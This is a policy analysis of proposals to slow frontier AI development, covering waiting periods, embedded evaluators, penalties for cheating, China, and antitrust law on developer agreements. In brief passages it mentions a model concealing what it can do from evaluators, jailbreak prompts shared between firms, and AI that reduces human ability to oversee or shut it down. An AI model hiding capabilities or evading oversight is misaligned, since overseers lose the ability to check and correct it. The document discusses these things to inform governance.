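Lifland estimates that if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

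Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could split one large advance into ten small ones and argue that none was significant. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

Even the longer wait would gain much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so his plan depends heavily on the block at capability thresholds. Lifland doubts that method and would rather cap the computing power used for AI research. He thinks risk assessment is still too immature to prevent disputes over which models are safe enough. He still supports letting the government block a model, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge themselves. A cap on computing power avoids those disputes but creates others about what counts as research.

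### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would work inside a developer, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei says they would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators.

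Unlike a visiting auditor, the evaluators can watch a process as it happens. To check the 14-day wait, for instance, they could examine records of which model researchers used on which day. If researchers run 2,000 jobs a week and the evaluators inspect 50 at random, they would have only a 2.5% chance of finding a single forbidden job, but about a 92% chance of finding at least one if there were 100. Random checks should therefore catch a breach large enough to affect the race, if the records are complete and the evaluators can recognise a forbidden job.

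Recognising one is difficult because Anthropic's rule still lets safety and security researchers use the new model during the wait. Much safety work also makes a model more useful, so evaluators would have to judge why researchers ran an experiment as well as what they did. They could also miss work on computers the company hadn't told them about, and they can't be sure that a model is showing them everything it can do. Leicht warns that if AI systems build new generations quickly enough, even embedded evaluators may struggle to tell whether development is proceeding safely.

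What evaluators report, and to whom, matters as much as what they see. If they report only to the company they evaluate, its rivals have no more reason to slow down than before. A short public statement on whether the company kept to the limit would reassure rivals and reveal few trade secrets.

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors can do their work because the law requires banks to admit them and backs them with large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth as much would soon apply for those jobs, and those paid the same would probably depend on money from people invested in the company. He compares the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's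 relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

Amodei's November outline would require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, which would resolve the objection about legal force. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can withdraw evaluators' access. The outline does less to address how evaluators are paid. Paying them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat pollution study, would help, but the fund would need a lot of money to compete with AI salaries. Banning evaluators from joining the company they evaluated for a year or two afterwards would also help, although it would make it harder to recruit from an already small group of experts.

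### Detection and penalties

As with a safety standard, the expected penalty for secretly breaking a pacing agreement must exceed the gain. In the two-developer game with *g* at 20, the penalty itself must be above 10/*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection. If that chance is 50%, the penalty must be above 20.

False alarms raise the required penalty. If evaluators also wrongly accuse an honest company with probability *q*, the penalty has to exceed 10/(*p* − *q*), which is 25 when *p* is 50% and *q* is 10%. An honest company would then expect to lose 2.5 per round to mistaken penalties, still much less than the 20 it would lose if both developers raced.

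Companies may not need a court to impose the penalty. Suppose both return to racing permanently once either detects a breach. Each then earns 30 a round instead of 50. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating is 10 for each future round, so cheating is unprofitable if the agreement would otherwise have lasted more than one further round.

This works badly near the end of a race. If a developer expects its next model to settle the contest, there are no later rounds in which to punish it. The prize is also likely to be larger. If *g* rises to 50, a developer that cheats takes the whole market and gains 40. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must then be above 80 to deter cheating. Companies can most easily enforce a pacing agreement themselves while many rounds of competition remain. Later they need an outside authority that can stop a training run before it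 finishes, because a fine may matter little to a company that has won the whole market.

### Whether companies can slow down alone

If companies can slow down whenever they choose, they may not need an agreement. According to Leicht, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, is sceptical about recursive self-improvement and wants companies to put more computing power into good products and less into a process they might not control. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might make a similar shift. A company that did this would slow its research and earn more from its customers now.

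In a related argument in July, Mowshowitz said that companies were spending far too little on alignment and that each would benefit from spending more, because it should help sales. At that stage he opposed forcing everyone to slow down, partly because the available tools were poor. After the Hugging Face incident, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe alignment problems.

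The pauses since July show that a single company can slow development without help from regulators, at least for a few weeks. Amodei and Hassabis had earlier suggested that none could, as Semafor reported. But a company that uses its chips to serve customers may have a worse product next year than one that uses them for research. In Gan's model, most of the danger remains when one of three companies almost stops its capability research. Companies can therefore begin alone, but a year-long slowdown would probably need a common limit.

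### Whether pacing protects the leader

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Before the September essay, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* had already objected that a ten-person start-up couldn't afford to comply with rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size.

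Amodei's outline addresses the point about start-ups by covering only companies at or near the frontier. Willison reports that Anthropic also said it "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The delays in November are evidence against the charge that Anthropic only supports limits that require no sacrifice from it. But Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which will do little to reassure a company that is behind.

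How much a limit protects the leading company depends on its design. If every company may raise its capability by the same amount each year, a company that leads by six months keeps that lead for as long as the rule lasts. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier instead helps followers catch up, because the leader has to wait while a follower can use its newest model immediately. The follower may gain up to 90 days on the leader with each generation. Such a limit would be harder to dismiss as self-serving, and Anthropic has adopted roughly this one for itself. A legal version could still favour the leader if it covered every company near the frontier rather than only the leader.

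### China and open-weight developers

An American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. By Lifland's estimates, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, or roughly 30% to 80% of that lead. The lead might shrink by less than this, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models.

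Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve the United States' lead while its companies slow down. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei would also seek agreements with China, starting with the easiest, which could be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The two countries might then agree to test models before release, and eventually to limit recursive self-improvement. Amodei argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left both sides with a deterrent.

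Lifland thinks this order is wrong. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably essential. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it was serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume research, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

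Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, an agreement among American companies could provide a useful part of that time, but if Lifland is right, it would provide very little of the time needed. An American pause without China would signal commitment by giving up progress, but China might use the time to catch up. The two governments have made a modest start on cooperation. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this wouldn't let either country inspect the other's data centres.

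Open-weight developers, wherever they are based, can observe a waiting period only by delaying publication, because others could use a published model for AI research the same day. This hardly matters while open models trail closed ones. But if the leading developers slowed down enough for an open model to catch up, the next open release could let everyone skip the wait.

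## What competition law allows rivals to agree

An agreement between rival developers to slow development could be illegal. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, generally forbids rivals to agree to compete less, and two developers that promise each other to wait 90 days before using a new model are agreeing to compete less. The law still allows them to cooperate on much other safety work.

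### How US courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. It need not be in writing, but the companies must have committed themselves to a common plan, and acting alike is not enough. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI, after reading about it, independently decides to do the same, they have not agreed to anything. Anthropic's 14-day wait is legal for this reason.

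Publicly inviting rivals to follow is riskier than acting alone. In 2006, the FTC settled with Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher that had used an investor call to propose ending a price war with its main rival. The FTC didn't need to show that the rival had accepted.

If there was an agreement, the court must classify it. Some kinds are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without considering whether they did any good. They include agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide customers. Prosecutors can treat these as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and one participant may have to pay the whole sum.

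Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases at the first stage, so a safety agreement is much more likely to survive if a judge regards it as a technical standard than as a limit on output.

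### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

The main obstacle to a safety agreement is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to do cheap, hurried work, making bridges and buildings dangerous. AI developers make a similar argument about races.

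The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the society was right about bridges. It held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence based on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Congress had already chosen competition, and only Congress could make an exception for dangerous products. The Court ruled similarly in 1986 against Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers, supposedly to protect patients from bad decisions about their care.

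Suppose developers agree to delay a model by three months. Customers lose $10 billion because they get it later and gain $4 billion because it is more reliable, while people who never use it avoid $30 billion in expected harm. The agreement leaves society $24 billion better off. But a court that counts only the effects on competition for customers would ignore the $30 billion, weigh at most the $4 billion gain against the $10 billion loss, and condemn the agreement.

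Companies can still defend a safety rule that makes competition work better. The Court said that ethical rules could do this. A ban on false safety claims is a good example, because customers need to be able to trust those claims to choose sensibly. A trusted test might also persuade hospitals to buy AI they would otherwise avoid. These arguments work much better for rules about reliability, which customers want, than for rules about harm to bystanders.

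### The European test

The first question under Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty is also whether an agreement between companies has the object or effect of restricting competition. Such an agreement is still allowed if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

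This gives safety a more obvious place than US law does, since a safer model is a better product. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some joint environmental and social standards if, among other conditions, companies remain free to exceed them. Benefits to people who aren't customers are harder to count, because the Commission generally wants the people who benefit to overlap substantially with the customers the agreement harms. A US exemption would not protect a developer in Europe.

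### Five agreements

The same steps give very different answers for five things that developers might agree to do:

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Share software flaws | Rule of reason, low risk | Adding prices, customers or release dates |
| Use a common safety test | Rule of reason, low risk | Agreeing not to test any further, or designing the test to exclude a rival |
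| Hire a shared auditor | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Passing secrets between members, or fixing auditors' pay |
| Release no model before it passes a test | Uncertain, high risk | Letting competitors decide who passes |
| Cap the pace of development | Probably illegal under either test | Keeping the cap secret, or punishing companies that refuse to join |

Agreeing to share information about flaws carries the least legal risk. If Google tells OpenAI about a prompt that defeats both companies' safeguards, they have agreed to exchange information, but neither has promised to sell less or charge more. A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to customers, who get safer products. Even so, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, contrasts AI threats with ordinary cyber threats, for which current law explicitly allows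 companies to share information.

Agreeing on a common safety test also carries fairly little legal risk, because courts usually accept that technical standards help buyers compare products. But courts become suspicious when competitors rig a standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had filled a standards meeting with people it had recruited to keep plastic conduit out of the safety code. Open-weight developers could make the same complaint about an AI test that their models would fail no matter how harmless the models were.

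A shared auditor might also pass one developer's secrets to another, or competitors might use it against a company they dislike. The Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable in 1982 after volunteers from the industry used its name to cast doubt on a rival's boiler safety device. Some remedies for weak audits also raise competition concerns. If developers paid auditors from a common fund, they would be jointly setting the price of audits, so an independent body should set the fees. If they promised one another not to hire evaluators, that would be the kind of no-poaching agreement that led the Justice Department to sue Google, Apple and other technology companies in 2010. It would be less risky for evaluators to accept the same restriction in their contracts with an independent body.

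An agreement not to release a model until it passes a test is much more open to legal challenge, because it stops a company from selling something that customers want. Defendants would call it a safety standard and argue for the rule of reason. But in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a heater maker to sue a gas association that had refused its seal of approval, where gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. A plaintiff could also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as publishing the test results and letting customers decide. That would work well for a model that makes frequent mistakes but poorly for one that helps make biological weapons, because the people at risk aren't the ones deciding whether to buy it.

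A cap on the pace of development is the most vulnerable of the five to an antitrust challenge. It is meant to give customers better models later than competition would, which resembles a limit on output. Defendants could argue that courts have too little experience of such agreements to condemn them per se. They would probably still lose under the rule of reason, because the agreement is meant to restrict competition and, under *Professional Engineers*, courts must disregard its main benefit.

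Developers can avoid this problem by persuading Congress to impose the cap. A company that obeys a law has not made an agreement with its rivals. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court has also protected competitors that lobby together, even for rules that would suppress competition. Informal encouragement from officials gives much less protection. Oil companies that jointly propped up petrol prices in the 1930s argued that the government had known and approved, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1940 because no statute had authorised the scheme. Developers that set joint limits at the White House's suggestion would face the same difficulty.

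### How carmakers cooperated against cleaner cars

Cooperation on protective technology can make people less safe. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association over devices to reduce smog. The companies had presented their joint research and royalty-free patent sharing as a way to reduce smog sooner. The government alleged that since 1953 they had used this cooperation to avoid competing. According to the complaint, they agreed to install devices only on a common date, limited publicity about their research and tried more than once to delay installation.

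The companies settled that October without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential research on them. It also required them to license the relevant patents to others without charge.

In July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run an illegal cartel between 2009 and 2014. The companies acknowledged their part. Their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gas by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank could inject more of it between refills. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and expected AdBlue consumption. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the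 technology to do so.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel that restricted only technical development, not prices, and it reduced the fines partly for that reason. The Commission found no problem with other parts of the cooperation, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler neck and joint work on software to control the dose.

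The carmakers' meetings were useful for settling how parts should fit, but they did harm when the companies also agreed how hard to try. AI developers could make the same mistake without meaning to harm the public. Suppose one company tests models for 60 days and its rivals for 20, and all of them adopt a common standard of 30. The rivals improve, but if the standard is also a maximum, the most careful company halves its testing and no company has a reason to find out what 90 days would reveal. A safety agreement should therefore set a minimum and explicitly allow any member to exceed it, advertise that it does so, and publish what it finds.

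Enforcers can also be too suspicious of cooperation. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the case in early 2020 without taking action. An investigation like that takes up money and management time even if the company has done nothing wrong, and an AI developer that has quarrelled with the administration may worry more than its rivals about being investigated.

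### The September 2026 lawsuit

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in northern California on 18 September, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers would get less for their money as a result.

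According to the complaint, the coordination took place largely in public on 12 September, through Amodei's essay and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

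These are allegations, and as of early December 2026, eleven weeks into the case, no court had found that the companies made an agreement or broke the law. The four companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment when the suit appeared.

The plaintiffs will first have difficulty showing an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest one, and parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. The plaintiffs can describe Amodei's essay as an invitation and the replies as acceptances, but the replies fixed no date, rate or model, and the companies have since acted differently, with Anthropic delaying its next model on its own terms. Evidence of private promises would make the case much stronger. The three developers' talks about a standards body began before the essay, so the plaintiffs will presumably request records of those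 talks if the judge lets the case proceed.

Plaintiffs must also show a loss. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and an agreed slowdown makes the service worth 5% less for a year. Each loses $12, and together they lose $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. The 5% would be hard to prove because nobody knows what the companies would otherwise have released or whether it would have worked well. But a company's lawyers might advise against the next safety meeting even if they expected to win in court.

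### Whether companies need new protection

Amodei expected this problem in his September essay, where he wrote that the government need not take part in developers' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver. He is right about some kinds of cooperation, since companies can share flaws, write tests and give evaluators access now at modest risk. Amodei's request makes more sense for a common limit on development.

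Some evidence suggests that legal caution also obstructs less ambitious cooperation. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane argue for legislation and quote Meserole's testimony on the use of distillation to copy a rival's model. He said that members of the Frontier Model Forum had been cautious even in discussing how to identify it and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Schnabel and Crane add that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers, though only off the record.

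This evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole works for the developers' own industry body, and Schnabel and Crane disclose that they developed a legislative proposal and contributed to the bill they defend. Legal risk is also a convenient explanation for a company that would rather not help a competitor. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI points out that if companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (press release from Senator Banks's office, 2026).

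### Guidance, review letters and existing statutes

The possible remedies protect against different opponents:

| Remedy | Protection from federal enforcers | Protection from private lawsuits | Would it cover an agreed delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | None beyond the ordinary tests | None beyond the ordinary tests | Probably not |
| Agency guidance | A general statement of what they accept | None | Only if the agencies chose to include it |
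| Business review letter | A statement about one proposal | None | In theory |
| Joint research and standards statute | Rule of reason | Single damages after notification | No |
| Proposed exemption | A defence the company must prove | A defence the company must prove | Yes, after notice |

Agency guidance would be the quickest to provide. The FTC and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them. They have since asked the public what new guidelines should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied in May by asking for guidance on AI safety and security.

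Cybersecurity offers a useful precedent. Companies were once afraid to tell competitors about hacking attempts, so in April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law was not, and should not be, an obstacle to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. But guidance can't stop a customer or a state from suing. Schnabel and Crane note in Just Security that enough doubt remained for Congress to pass an explicit exemption in December 2015. They think the exemption changed the limits of the law very little but made them much clearer.

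Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, which says in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that works today but reasonable for the rules of a new standards body. In March 2020, however, the agencies promised to answer questions about pandemic projects within seven days, and they could make the same promise for urgent AI risks.

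The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from private plaintiffs. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government, a plaintiff who wins can collect only its actual losses. In the subscription example, that would mean $600 million instead of $1.8 billion. The act suits a formal research project with a contract and a budget, but not an engineer's urgent call to a rival. It also excludes most agreements that restrict what members research separately, so it wouldn't protect a cap on development.

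In 2004, Congress extended the act to standards bodies, with two limits that matter for the planned Standards Authority. The body must be open and balanced, with a right of appeal, which would be hard if three developers controlled it. The reduced damages protect only the body, not the companies that take part. Lawfare suggests that Congress could add safe harbours for safety work to existing frameworks such as this act, or copy the cybersecurity exemption.

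The president already has a power that resembles Amodei's waiver. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive arrangement couldn't achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 for an agreement on medical supplies. Section 708 could probably cover some AI threats, but only if the administration wanted an agreement.

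### The proposed exemption

Members of Congress first tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta proposed one in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Congressional Record for 13 July contains a similar amendment from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which left it available for later consideration without adopting it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill.

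Ten days after filing the amendment, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced it in the House, where it has nine co-sponsors from both parties, according to the American Institute of Physics' record of science legislation (AIP, 2026).

The bill covers six kinds of risk:

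- Theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
- Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
- AI that substantially reduces people's ability to oversee it or shut it down.
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
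- Weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and help each other address them. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, provided they first tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they intend to restrict. A company that receives information must have reasonable controls to keep it from being useful for other purposes, for example by withholding jailbreak reports from its product teams.

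Schnabel and Crane describe a case in which coordinated delay could help. Suppose three developers finish equally capable models, and each would like to limit access to trusted partners so that foreign companies can't copy its model's abilities. If two do so and the third sells to everyone, foreign companies copy those abilities anyway and the first two lose customers. The government now asks developers to voluntarily give it 30 days to review a model before release. Schnabel and Crane also suggest that developers might jointly offer more time, since each could fear losing ground if it did so alone.

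The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the conduct to have another purpose. This test is demanding because real decisions have mixed motives. A 60-day delay might fix a hacking risk while also saving each company money on a launch it wasn't ready for, and jurors could reasonably disagree about which motive mattered more. A defence also doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and companies may have to hand over years of emails before a court accepts it, so cautious lawyers might still advise against the most ambitious agreements.

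The bill is otherwise generous. It requires notice but not approval, sets no waiting period and doesn't limit how long a delay may last. The notice stays secret, so a customer or smaller competitor might never learn why several companies had postponed their models. The bill expressly excludes price fixing, market division and boycotts from the clause on sharing information, but not from the clause on delays. The exclusive-purpose test would still disqualify a delay meant mainly to raise prices, but Congress could easily extend the exclusion to both clauses.

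The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the department could show that the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall. Latta's amendment required companies to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and let either agency remove the protection by determining that the companies weren't acting in good faith. That would guard better against abuse but give companies less certainty, especially when officials disliked one of them.

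Most ordinary reliability problems would fall outside the bill. Developers could discuss a model that helps hackers shut down a power grid, but they would have no new protection if they jointly delayed releasing models that invent legal cases or delete customers' files. This limit is sensible because competition already gives developers a reason to fix faults that customers notice.

### Objections to an exemption

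The Trump administration is hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for protecting an established company from competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who leads the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to development.

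A company might sincerely ask for both, wanting a private agreement to fill the gap until a law binds everyone. But companies that could legally set their own limits would have less reason to press for a law, and they could choose limits that suited them. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". They share the administration's suspicion of the companies but still want structured safety talks.

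Most of the antitrust experts in a November panel for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the agencies' expertise, may conflict with *Professional Engineers*, and would invite companies to cite every other social goal as a defense. That expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are more useful for their arguments than for measuring how opinion divides.

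Guidance with a fast review procedure would be enough for sharing flaws, common tests and most shared audits, and the agencies could provide it without Congress. It would not be enough for an agreed delay, because subscribers could sue immediately. If Congress wants to allow such agreements, it should at least require developers to publish the existence and length of each delay, set an expiry date and let the Justice Department object before the delay begins. A law that imposed a delay directly would need no exemption and would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.
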